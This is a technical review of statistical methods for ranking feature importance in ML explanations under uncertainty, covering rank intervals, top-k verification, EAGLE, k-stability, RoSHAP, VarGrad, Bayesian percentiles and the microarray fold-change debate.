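Neuhof and Benjamini, who proposed rank intervals in *Confident Feature Ranking*, start from differences between pairs of features and turn them into positions. Their method works for global weights that are averages over cases, such as the mean absolute SHAP value. With n cases and p features it has four steps:

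1. For every pair of features, subtract one feature's absolute local weight from the other's in each case. This gives n differences with mean d̄ and standard deviation s_d.
2. Test whether the mean difference is above zero by computing t = d̄ / (s_d/√n), and do the same in the other direction. The subtraction takes place within each case, so the test already allows for correlation between the two features.
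3. Correct for the number of tests. Seven features need 42 of them, and at a level of 10% about four would come out significant by luck if all seven features were equally important. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 42, the next by 41, and so on. This keeps the chance of even one false comparison at or below the chosen level α.
4. Count the results. A feature's best possible position is 1 plus the number of features that are significantly larger, and its worst is p minus the number that are significantly smaller.

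Neuhof and Benjamini illustrate this with an XGBoost model that predicts demand for rental bikes in Washington, D.C. They explained 50 cases with TreeSHAP and set α to 10%. (They number the ranks from the bottom; the table counts from the top.)

| Feature | Weight | Features significantly larger | Features significantly smaller | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
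| Temperature | 33.8 | 2 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 3 | 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

All seven intervals are correct together with a probability of at least 90%. Four of the positions are secure, and the uncertain ones are in the middle of the chart. When Neuhof and Benjamini drew 1,000 new samples of 50 cases, this order came up 69.4% of the time, and the order with working day and month swapped came up 29.1%.

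Temperature is significantly larger than month, but working day is not significantly different from either, though it cannot equal both. Drawing a box around all three features and labeling it "tied" would hide the difference between temperature and month. The rank intervals alone also hide this difference, because the two features' intervals overlap at position 4. Ideally, a chart should therefore include the list of secure pairs.

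The intervals also give a top-k set that contains the true top k features with a probability of at least 1 − α. The set includes every feature whose best position is k or better. For k = 3, it consists of hour, year, temperature and working day. It has four members because the data cannot rule out temperature or working day.

In most tests, all true positions fell inside their intervals almost 100% of the time, well above the guaranteed 90%. This was true both in simulations with normally distributed weights and with SHAP values from random forests and XGBoost models. A simpler method, which resamples the cases and takes quantiles of each feature's rank, fell below 90% in some conditions.

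Coverage so far above the target means the intervals are wider than necessary. For XGBoost models explained on 1,000 cases, a feature's best and worst positions were on average two to three places apart with ten features, and 14 to 16 places apart with fifty. Exact ties widen the intervals further. In the Nomao dataset, 31 of the 118 features had a weight of zero, and each got the interval from 88 to 118. More data cannot narrow these intervals, so Neuhof and Benjamini recommend removing irrelevant features before ranking the rest.

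The method failed badly for weights with extremely long tails, where rare cases strongly influence a feature's average. In one simulation with a random forest and 30 features, all the intervals were right in only 8% of runs with 100 cases, and in 1% with 3,000 cases. Min-P, a correction that uses resampling to allow for dependence between the tests, did better but also got worse with more data, falling from 63% to 14%. A plausible reason is that with more cases the test detects smaller differences, while the averages still depend on a few extreme values. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest a test that is robust to such values, but a test that discounts them would compare something other than the averages on the chart.

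The bike intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of cases to explain, since the model is fixed and TreeSHAP is exact. The same procedure can cover refit uncertainty if each row represents a retrained model instead of a case. Neuhof and Benjamini did this for the COMPAS data with 10 and with 40 random forests, each trained on about 3,000 of 6,172 records. The forests must have shared many records, so their weights were not independent. Golchian and Wright apply a correction to refits with shared data, which would presumably widen these rank intervals.

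### Verifying the top of an existing ranking

A reader with a chart of twenty features rarely needs the order of the last ten. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, check only the top of the ranking, which lets them detect smaller differences. Their procedure compares the first feature with every feature below it. If the largest p-value among these comparisons is at most α, the first position counts as verified and the procedure moves to the second. It stops at the first position that fails. The probability that any verified position is wrong is at most α.

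This procedure needs no correction for the number of comparisons, because a position passes only if its weakest comparison does. But the same data are used to select the top feature and to test it, so the p-value is conditional on that feature having come first. When the weakest comparison is with the runner-up, this makes the p-value twice as large as in an ordinary one-sided test.

In the running example, the chance of a swap between A and B was 29%, so the p-value for A's first place is 0.58, and the procedure verifies nothing. A second version checks the top-k set without its internal order, comparing each feature inside the set with each one outside. For k = 3, the largest p-value is about 0.05, for A against D, so the set of A, B and C is verified at α = 0.1, although the order of the three is unknown. Rank intervals at the same level are less informative here. With Holm's correction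 for twelve tests, only B and C are significantly larger than D, so A's interval runs from 1 to 4.

To test the error rates, Goldwasser and Hooker trained small neural networks on five datasets. They explained 30 cases from each dataset 50 times, both with Kernel SHAP and with Shapley sampling, which estimates each feature's weight separately. They treated the most common top ranking across the 50 runs as the true one. The highest error rate for any case was 4% at α = 0.05, 8% at α = 0.1 and 12% at α = 0.2. The theory assumes that the errors of different features are independent, which is not strictly true of Kernel SHAP, but its error rates also stayed within α.

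Few positions passed the check, though. For the Shapley values of the network trained on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, the check failed to verify the top feature on over 25% of inputs at α = 0.05. The median number of verified positions was one at that level and two at α = 0.2. These runs used as many samples as the SHAP software uses by default for Kernel SHAP, so the top feature in many ordinary charts might well fail the same check.

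On the same data, the approach of Neuhof and Benjamini tended to verify fewer top positions at every α. The comparison is a little unfair to rank intervals, because they also rank the lower features. With both approaches, a cautious chart of a noisy explanation contains little information. A failed check means only that there were too few samples to separate the features, and for a fixed model, more sampling can often change that.

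### Sampling until the top k are stable

Goldwasser and Hooker therefore also propose two algorithms that keep sampling until the top k pass. The first, StableSHAP, starts with 100 samples per feature and runs the check. If features i and j fail, it estimates how many samples each would need for their difference to become significant:

n = z² · (vᵢ + vⱼ) / (φᵢ − φⱼ)²

Here v is the variance of a single sample and z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. It then discards the samples for these two features, draws new ones and tests again.

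The algorithm discards the old samples because repeatedly testing the same growing dataset until a result is significant would produce too many false positives. Fresh samples only partly solve this, because two exactly tied features can still pass each round with probability up to α, so their total chance of passing over several rounds can exceed α. A cap of 10,000 samples per feature limits the number of rounds. In the experiments, the highest error rates were exactly at the limit, 10% for α = 0.1 and 20% for α = 0.2.

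StableSHAP draws more samples for the features whose order is in doubt. In one case from the Adult census data, marital status was so far ahead of the other features that it needed only the first 100 samples. Plain Shapley sampling, which divides the same total number of samples equally among all features, had higher error rates in every setting, and these often exceeded α.

The second algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, uses Kernel SHAP with a sequential test that remains valid however often the data are checked. It made fewer errors, at most 8%, but it needs stronger evidence. With a cap of 50,000 samples, it could verify the set of the top five features on all five datasets, but their order in only one of ten combinations of dataset and α. A developer who doesn't need the order within the top five can use far fewer samples.

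The error rates of both algorithms cover only the easier cases, those in which the algorithm reached a verified result in at least 90% of runs. The guarantee is also stricter than that of SHAP@k, a procedure by Kariyappa and colleagues that accepts a feature within a tolerance ε of the true top k. Without such a tolerance, almost equal features can use up the whole budget. Both algorithms address only sampling uncertainty, so a verified top five can still change when the developer retrains the network.

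### Choosing perturbations that narrow the intervals

LIME, like Kernel SHAP, cannot spend extra samples on a single feature. It can, however, choose which perturbations to run through the model. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, present a method for this called EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations). It uses the same Bayesian regression as BayesLIME, in which the matrix V describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. EAGLE begins with ten random perturbations, generates a pool of 1,000 candidates and gives each candidate z the score

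π(z) · zᵀVz

It runs the model on the ten candidates with the highest scores, updates V and repeats this until it has used 500 perturbations.

The factor zᵀVz measures how uncertain the linear formula's prediction is at z, and π(z) is the proximity of z to the case. BayesLIME also has an option for choosing perturbations, but it scores them by predictive uncertainty alone, so it can pick distant ones that hardly count in the regression. Chugh and colleagues prove that, when perturbations are chosen one at a time, their score selects the candidate expected to add the most information about the weights.

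They explained 50 cases from each of six datasets several times and compared the top five features between runs by Jaccard similarity:

| Dataset | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Adult | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| Magic (gamma-ray telescope) | 0.617 | 0.785 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.755 | 0.825 |

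Two top-five sets that share four features have a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, which is about the BayesLIME average on the Adult data. If every pair of EAGLE runs shared at least four features, EAGLE's average of 0.822 would mean that nearly half of the pairs agreed on all five. EAGLE was more stable than BayesLIME on every dataset, but other LIME variants were more stable than EAGLE on COMPAS and ImageNet. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 perturbations to reduce overall uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500.

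EAGLE's saving is in calls to the model. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 perturbations took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with ordinary LIME. Judging by its times for 50 and 500 perturbations, LIME could process roughly 40,000 random perturbations in the time EAGLE needs for 500 chosen ones. That would cut LIME's sampling error to about a ninth of what it is with 500. Chugh and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal running time. EAGLE is probably worth using when each call to the model is slow or costs money.

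EAGLE does not target the ranking either; it reduces uncertainty about the weights as a whole, whether or not it is unclear which of two features ranks fifth. V depends on the perturbations and their proximity but not on the model's outputs, so the method would choose the same candidates from the same pools for any model. The narrower intervals still cover only sampling uncertainty.

### How many top features can repeated runs separate?

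A developer who cannot change the explanation method can simply run it many times and look at how far the results overlap. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, turn this into a number that they call k-stability. They explain each case 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's weight over the runs. For two features with distributions p and q, the distance is

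d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features has a distance of at least 0.9. The smallest possible value is 1, because a single feature has no rival, so an explanation with k = 1 has no secure order at all.

If both weights vary normally, with equal spread σ and independent errors, the distance reaches the 0.9 threshold when their means are 2.67σ apart. By the swap formula, such a pair changes places in about 3% of runs. The measure therefore describes what to expect from one run, whereas rank intervals and verified positions concern the true weights, and more sampling makes the estimates of those weights more precise.

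Conti and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME, DiCE and a baseline that assigns random weights. DiCE derives feature weights from altered copies of a case that receive a different prediction. For random forests on four datasets, the table gives the share of cases in which the first method was at least as k-stable as the second. Ties count for both methods.

| Comparison | Churn | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phones |
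|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP against LIME | 100% | 100% | 74% | 96% |
| LIME against SHAP | 0% | 0% | 36% | 16% |
| LIME against DiCE | 98% | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| DiCE against LIME | 20% | 30% | 32% | 18% |
| Random weights against DiCE | 96% | 34% | 64% | 82% |

SHAP did best and LIME second, and results were similar for three other types of model. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical weights on every run, so all features were separable, however close their weights. DiCE was often no more stable than random weights, presumably because both usually had a k of 1.

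A version for sets requires only that each feature in the top k be separable from every feature outside it. For LIME on the Churn data, about 60% of explanations had a separable top six, but only about 30% had a separable top four. A chart that always shows the same number of features may therefore cut the list between features that can't be separated, and placing the cutoff at a gap in the weights could give a more stable set.

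As Conti and colleagues acknowledge, the main limitation of k-stability is that a method can get the highest possible score by returning arbitrary but distinct constants, which explain nothing. A faithful method can also score low because the true weights are close together. The measure also compares the two distributions separately, so it has the same problem as comparing overlapping intervals. If two weights rise and fall together from run to run, their distributions can overlap even though the features never change places. Counting how often the order reverses within the same 50 runs would avoid this problem without new data.

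### Comparing two features on the same tree

For decision trees, Zhu and colleagues offer a way to compare two uncertain weights directly. Their intervals give the range of a SHAP value when a few extra training cases of unknown class join the leaves of a fixed tree. Suppose a leaf holds three cases, two of them in the target class, and two more arrive. The leaf's value w then lies between 2/5 and 4/5. Suppose all other leaves hold too many cases to change much, and two features have the weights 0.5(w − 0.2) and 0.4(w − 0.2). Their intervals are [0.10, 0.30] and [0.08, 0.24], which overlap over most of their length. But both weights depend on the same leaf, so their difference is 0.1(w − 0.2), which lies between 0.02 and 0.06, and the first feature ranks higher for every possible w.

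Zhu and colleagues call this difference the pairwise margin:

γᵢⱼ(w) = φᵢ(w) − φⱼ(w) = Σ (aᵢ,ℓ − aⱼ,ℓ) · w_ℓ

The sum runs over the leaves ℓ, and aᵢ,ℓ is the factor by which leaf ℓ enters the weight of feature i. To check a ranking of n features, a program computes the smallest possible margin for each of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs. If all these margins are positive, the whole order is secure. If only the margin between features 1 and 2 is not, feature 2 still ranks above feature 3, and so does feature 1 if the smallest possible margin between features 1 and 3 is also positive. Instead of fixing the number of extra cases in advance, a developer can raise it until the top-k sets of too many people change, which shows how much uncertainty the rankings can withstand.

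Zhu and colleagues leave testing margins to future work, and their experiments rely on whether intervals overlap. In one experiment, a tree predicts that a patient does not have diabetes. With two extra cases, the magnitude of the glucose weight lies in [0.133, 0.141], that of body mass index in [0.122, 0.135] and that of age in [0.053, 0.073]. Glucose and body mass index are clearly the top two. They call the order of these two ambiguous because the intervals overlap, but testing the margin might well determine which is larger.

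A second version of the method averages the lower and upper ends over random placements of the extra cases. The intervals for the same patient shrink to [0.135, 0.138] and [0.128, 0.131], and glucose ranks first. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lower ends for some placements fall below their average, so the average is not a lower limit.

The margins cover uncertainty in the leaf values but not in the splits of the tree, which usually change when a developer retrains it. Zhu and colleagues retrained each model on 100 resampled datasets and found that weights with wider intervals still tended to vary more between the retrained models. The average rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. The widths therefore indicate which weights are least stable, but not whether the intervals are wide enough to contain the retrained values.

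### Keeping only the comparisons on which all good models agree

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to whole models in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They consider every model of a given type whose training error is at most ε. Feature i ranks above feature j only if it has the larger weight in all of these models; otherwise the pair is left unordered. Features whose weight is positive in some models and negative in others are left out of the ranking. The resulting order is partial, so it lacks completeness, one of the three properties that cannot all hold at once under the impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues.

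An example from Laberge and colleagues shows how the partial order differs from averaging. They generated data with four features, in which the first two play exactly the same role, the third matters less and the fourth has no effect. They then trained five neural networks and explained one case in which the first two features had equal values. The average SHAP weights were 3.90, 4.65, 2.23 and −0.15, which ranks the second feature highest. Four of the networks agreed with this order, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, reversed the first two. Because of this disagreement, the partial order correctly leaves the first two features unranked relative to each other and places both above the third. It leaves out the fourth because the networks disagree about its sign.

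Five networks are only a sample of the good models. For some types of model, including additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can search all of them by optimisation. They look for the model that is most favourable to feature j, and if i still has the larger weight there, the comparison is secure. For additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, the difference between two weights can take any value in the range

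D ± c · √(ε − L)

where L is the lowest possible training error, D is the difference in the model that achieves it, and c is a constant for the pair. Whether the range includes zero decides the matter, just as with the interval of a difference between two noisy weights. But no probability comes with it. The guarantee is that all models within the tolerance agree, and a single dissenting model is enough to remove a comparison.

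The choice of ε therefore determines how much the chart can contain. Laberge and colleagues plot the number of secure comparisons against ε and choose a point beyond which raising ε slightly loses few further comparisons. For house prices, they allowed models up to 200 dollars more error than the best model, on houses worth roughly 50,000 to 500,000 dollars. The predictions for the cheapest house still ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars. In all the models, the quality of the building and the small first floor were the most important reasons for its low price. The sign of the weight for garage area differed between models, although it was clearly negative in the bar chart of a single model.

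A chart can keep its bars in magnitude order and also show a partial order, with lines between the bars marking the secure pairs. The two orders are compatible because the secure comparisons hold in every model within the tolerance by definition, and Laberge and colleagues prove that they also hold for the average SHAP weights of any group of such models.

The partial order reflects agreement only among models of one type. If those are random forests, an equally accurate logistic regression could still rank the features differently. The partial order also leaves out sampling uncertainty, because the method assumes the weights are exact. In the house price example, Laberge and colleagues removed one feature from every pair with a rank correlation above 0.55, since they expected such pairs to make the models disagree more. The chart would probably have had fewer secure comparisons if they had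 kept those features.

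## What happened when uncertainty-aware orders were tested?

Researchers have tested uncertainty-aware orders on genes, molecules, photographs and electrical signals, and these often did better than a ranking from a single run. But measuring a spread takes many runs, and averaging those runs would also improve on a single one, so comparing an uncertainty-aware order with the plain average of the same runs is more informative. Not all of the studies make this comparison, and the results of those that do depend a good deal on the outcome they measure.

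### RoSHAP

RoSHAP, a ranking score published in May 2026, uses the bootstrap. Each run draws a new training set from the original one at random with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The procedure retrains the model on this set and adds up each feature's absolute SHAP values over the cases. After many runs every feature has a distribution of weights, and its score is

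(1 − P₀) · m² / s

P₀ is the probability that the weight is zero, for example because no tree splits on the feature, m is the typical weight, and s is the standard deviation of the weights across runs. The factor 1 − P₀ lowers the score of features that the model uses only occasionally. The rest of the formula is the squared-weight rule with refit uncertainty as the spread, so a feature has to be both strong and stable to score well. Since s measures how much individual refits differ, it settles at a fixed value as the number of runs grows, whereas a standard error would shrink towards zero.

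A test of RoSHAP used simulated data with 1,000 features, of which only ten carried a signal. RoSHAP placed eight of the ten in its top 12. SHAP from a single run placed five in its top 12 according to the results table, but four according to the accompanying text.

Nobody knows the right order for real data, so the developers took each method's top features and compared how well models predicted with them. The alternatives were single-run SHAP, LIME, information gain, and the gain that tree libraries report, which measures how much a feature's splits improve the fit.

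| Dataset | Prediction | Cases | Features | Result for RoSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub | Type of leukaemia | 72 | 7,129 | Strong on accuracy and F1, comparable on two other measures |
| Musk | Whether a molecule is a musk | 6,598 | 166 | Largely tied with the others |
| UJIIndoorLoc | Longitude inside a building | 21,048 | 520 | Competitive |

The methods tied on the Musk data because many of its features have similar weights, so it makes little difference which ones a method selects. The leukaemia result is the most favourable, but it rests on 72 patients. If a fifth of them formed the test set, one patient would change the accuracy by about seven percentage points. The error bars in the comparison show how performance varies with the number of selected features, not how much it would vary with other patients.

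RoSHAP requires a lot of computation, and the leukaemia ranking took 500 refits. Its developers prove that a feature's total weight is approximately normal if no small group of cases dominates its variance. A mean and a standard deviation then describe the whole distribution, and estimating them takes fewer refits. In the leukaemia data, a few patients did dominate the variance, so the developers estimated the full distributions.

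### Does the gain come from the spread or from averaging?

The simulation compares a score built from many refits with a score from one, so averaging alone could produce a large improvement. Suppose 990 irrelevant features each have an average weight of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15 between refits, and a relevant feature has a weight of 0.70. In a single run, about four irrelevant features would exceed 0.70 by chance. Averaged over 100 independent runs, the largest irrelevant weight would be about 0.35, and the relevant feature would be far ahead without any division by s. Bootstrap runs all draw on the same original data, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging independent runs, but this limits RoSHAP too. In the simulations by Caraker and colleagues, averaging 25 models removed most of the swaps within correlated groups without any penalty for spread.

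None of the tests, including those the appendix repeats with several other types of model, compares RoSHAP with the mean SHAP weight over the same bootstrap runs. A median over runs appears only in the image examples, where the developers retrained an image classifier 50 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For a picture of a ship, the largest weight was on the water in one run and on the ship in another, while the RoSHAP map was mainly on the ship. The developers show the median map next to the RoSHAP map but score neither. Comparing RoSHAP with the mean would have been easy, since ranking by the mean required no further training.

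Dividing by the spread changes the order only when features differ in relative spread. If every feature's standard deviation were, say, 30% of its mean, m²/s would be proportional to m and both rules would give the same order.

Relative spread is largest for correlated features, because the weight shifts between them from one refit to another. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income each have a weight of 0.40 in half of the refits and 0.10 in the other half, with one high whenever the other is low. Each has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives a score of 0.42. A feature with a steady weight of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.03 scores 0.75 and ranks above both, even though the pair has a combined weight of 0.50 in every model. This ranking may be acceptable for a laboratory that wants a few dependable genes, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know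 what drives the predictions.

### VarGrad, which ranks pixels by variance

An older result seems to support sorting by spread alone. In image recognition, the features are pixels, and a common weight for a pixel is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines VarGrad, which computes the gradients for several copies of an image, each with random noise added, and gives every pixel the variance of its gradients. Sorting pixels by this variance is the same as applying the widest-first rule.

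Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested such rankings by removing pixels and retraining. They replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with an average colour, trained five new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the more useful information the removed pixels must have held. The table shows accuracy after they removed the top 90% of pixels:

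| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| One gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Mean squared gradient over 15 noisy copies | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Variance over 15 noisy copies (VarGrad) | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

VarGrad did far better than a single gradient, which was worse than chance. But the mean squared gradient, an average of magnitudes, did about as well as VarGrad. It was slightly behind on two datasets and ahead on Food 101. The two are also closely related, because

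mean squared gradient = variance + (mean gradient)²

Hooker and colleagues observed that the mean gradient of many images is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, so the last term has little effect and the two rankings are nearly the same.

The poor result for single gradients is partly due to their sign. Hooker and colleagues ranked these gradients from most positive to most negative, so pixels with a strong negative effect came last. Squaring the single gradients first, which ranks them by magnitude, gave a result slightly better than chance. The plain mean over noisy copies, which keeps the signs, left an accuracy of 65.0% on Birdsnap and 83.1% on Food 101, both worse than chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining squared gradients over several noisy copies, and the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the gradients' variance to their average size.

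The variance in VarGrad is also closer to an effect size, a measure of how strongly the output depends on a pixel, than to an estimation error. The network is fixed and the gradient at each noisy copy is exact, so if a pixel's gradient varies between copies, the network responds differently to that pixel in slightly different images. Drawing a thousand copies instead of 15 would measure this variance more precisely without making it smaller, whereas the sampling uncertainty of a LIME weight would shrink with more samples.

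VarGrad is a peculiar measure of effect size, though. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) showed in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that it depends only on how the gradient changes around the original image, not on the gradient at that image. For the function 5x₁ + x₂² near x₂ = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the gradient for x₁ is always 5, so its variance is zero. The gradient for x₂ is 2x₂, which has a variance of 0.04. VarGrad therefore ranks x₂ first, although a small change in x₁ has two and a half times the effect of the same change in x₂. The mean squared gradients are 25 for x₁ and 4.04 for x₂, which gives the opposite order. The derivation assumes a smooth function, but most image networks are only piecewise smooth, so it describes them approximately at best.

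The benchmark result may also owe something to the shape of the removed area. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and the mean squared gradient tended to remove whole objects, while other methods removed scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from bird photographs without consulting any explanation. When they chose the pixels individually at random, a retrained network still reached 62% accuracy. When they removed one random rectangle of the same total size, accuracy fell to 5%. A ranking can therefore do well simply by producing compact patches. (The retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out.)

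### Percentiles of relevance in Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its internal parameters instead of one fixed set. Each draw from the distribution gives a slightly different network with its own explanation, so every pixel has a range of weights. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed ranking pixels by a percentile of this range. If a pixel's 5th-percentile weight is positive, its weight is positive in 95% of the sampled networks. For positive weights, ranking by the 5th percentile is a version of the lower-bound rule. Negative weights go to the bottom of the list because the method keeps their sign.

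The sampled networks came from dropout, which switches off random units during training. Leaving it on after training gives a different network each time. Bykov and colleagues computed the weights with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. In one photograph, the standard explanation for the class "castle" gave positive weight to both the castle and a lamppost. At the 5th percentile, the castle's weight was still positive but the lamppost's was not.

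Bykov and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the top-ranked pixels with random values and recording how quickly the score of the true class fell, without retraining the model. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the score fell faster when pixels were ranked by the 5th or 25th percentile than by the standard explanation. On 300 ImageNet photographs, it fell faster for the 5th percentile. The advantage was mainly in roughly the top 12% of pixels. They note that low percentiles are worse at finding moderately relevant pixels.

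This experiment comes close to the comparison missing for RoSHAP, because the median of the sampled explanations uses the same networks as the 5th percentile but does not penalise spread. On the digits, the median did about as well as the standard explanation, so pooling many networks does not explain the 5th percentile's gain there. This evidence is modest, because replacing pixels with random values creates images unlike any in the training data, and the network's output may change for that reason as well as because of the lost information.

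Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, that the best percentile depends on the measure. They pasted digits onto random photographic backgrounds, which should be irrelevant to the prediction, and scored each explanation in two ways. The AUC is the probability that a random pixel of the digit has a higher weight than a random pixel of the background, so 0.5 is chance. The relevance mass is the share of all positive weight that falls on the digit. The table covers 10,000 images with 100 sampled explanations each. The networks were either trained separately as an ensemble or sampled with a Laplace approximation, which draws parameters from a normal distribution around those of one trained network.

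| Pixels ranked by | AUC, ensemble | Mass, ensemble | AUC, Laplace | Mass, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

With the ensemble, the 5th percentile puts practically all of its positive weight on the digit, but its AUC is far worse than chance. The 95th percentile does the reverse. This is probably because the weights of digit pixels vary more between networks. Suppose a digit pixel and a background pixel both average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Their weights are 1.64 and 0.16 at the 95th percentile, so the digit pixel ranks higher, but −1.64 and −0.16 at the 5th, so it ranks lower. The AUC would then depend mostly on the spread. As with VarGrad, a large spread is itself a sign that the network uses a pixel when the weights of irrelevant pixels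 stay close to zero. Madaan and colleagues found almost no such relationship between size and spread in their tabular data, so the result may not hold for a chart of loan features.

With the Laplace approximation, the 5th percentile had a lower mass than the average did. Its standard deviation across images was 0.41, which suggests that it worked well on most images and failed completely on others, perhaps because hardly any positive weight was left.

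On images of lung tissue, the AUC for locating cancer cells rose steadily with the percentile, from 0.60 at the 1st to 0.72 at the 99th, compared with 0.66 for the average. Bykov and colleagues suggest using low percentiles to find the areas most likely to be cancer and high ones for screening, where missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. This division is sensible, and it means that neither low nor high percentiles give the correct order for every purpose.

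How closely an explanation matches an object's location is also an imperfect measure of fidelity. In another of their experiments, a network recognised horses partly from a watermark in the corner of the photograph. The watermark had a high weight even at the 5th percentile, which is evidence that the network relied on it consistently. A score based on how much of the weight falls on the horse would have counted this correct explanation as an error.

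### Faults in electrical signals

In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of ranking feature weights from the same set of runs. They trained five networks, differing only in the random seed, to recognise 15 kinds of disturbance in the voltage of a power grid, such as a sag (a temporary drop) or a spike. The signals were synthetic, so the time of each disturbance was known exactly. To weight a point in time, they blanked out a short window of the signal and recorded the change in the predicted probability of the true class.

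Eight of the 15 disturbances fill nearly the whole signal, so almost any explanation scores perfectly on them. The results below are averages over the other seven. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the disturbed points and an equal number of top-ranked points. Mass is again the share of the total weight that falls on the disturbance.

| Points ranked by | Overlap | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from one network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
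| Mean of five networks | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| 5% quantile | 0.273 | 0.193 |
| 25% quantile | 0.282 | 0.182 |
| Median | 0.265 | 0.164 |
| 75% quantile | 0.224 | 0.154 |
| 95% quantile | 0.251 | 0.135 |
| Variance | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Standard deviation relative to the mean | 0.142 | 0.163 |

Averaging produced the whole gain in overlap, which depends only on which points rank at the top. The mean of five networks beat a single network by 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.049), and every order that used the spread did worse than the mean. Sorting by variance did worst, in contrast to VarGrad, because the variance here measures disagreement between networks. Averaging lowered mass, however, and the 5% quantile gave the best result on that measure.

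Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the edges of a disturbance, because the networks agree about its middle but not about where it begins and ends. A low quantile keeps the middle and suppresses the edges, so more of the remaining weight is in the right place. But the overlap measure always selects as many points as the disturbance has, so if true points at the edges rank low, it selects wrong points instead.

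Overlap varied widely between types of disturbance, which the averages don't show. For voltage interruptions, sorting by relative standard deviation gave an overlap of 0.332, compared with 0.105 for sorting by the mean. For swells, which are temporary rises in voltage, it gave 0.115, compared with 0.773 for the mean. The 95% quantile was best for spikes and the 5% quantile for oscillating transients. An engineer could use these differences only by knowing the type of disturbance and choosing the rule beforehand.

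Five networks are also few for measuring spread. Under the paper's formula, the 5% quantile of five values is the smallest one. If the weights are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five networks is typically off by about 35%, compared with 3% for RoSHAP's 500 refits on the leukaemia data. The confidence interval for the gain in overlap reflects the choice of test signals but not the choice of networks, so another five networks might give a somewhat different result.

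The study also checks its uncertainty bands. The range of weights from four networks contained the weight from a fifth 60.1% of the time, against an expected 60%. But any five values from the same source would pass this check, because the fifth is equally likely to take any of the five positions in order of size, and three of those are within the range of the other four. The result therefore does not show that the band contains a correct weight.

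The explanation method mattered more than the ranking rule for one measure. With the mean of the five networks, LIME had a mass of 0.409, compared with 0.147 for the blanking method, but its overlap was lower, at 0.225.

### Fold change or P-value in gene expression

Geneticists had a similar argument in the 2000s. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, and researchers use it to list the genes that differ most between two groups, such as diseased and healthy tissue. They can rank genes by fold change, the ratio of average activity in the two groups. On a logarithmic scale this is a difference, so it corresponds to the magnitude order. They can also rank genes by the P-value of a t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error and so corresponds to the ratio rule.

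Laboratories that studied similar samples often produced very different lists of differentially expressed genes, and some scientists blamed the technology. The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project measured the same samples at several sites and on several platforms. Using its data, *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* (2008) concluded that ranking by P-value alone could explain the disagreement. Lists, especially short ones, became much more reproducible when the researchers ranked genes by fold change and used a lenient P-value cutoff only to remove the least certain ones. *Investigation of reproducibility of differentially expressed genes in DNA microarrays* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2009) reports that lists based on fold change were also more reproducible in MAQC's study of rats.

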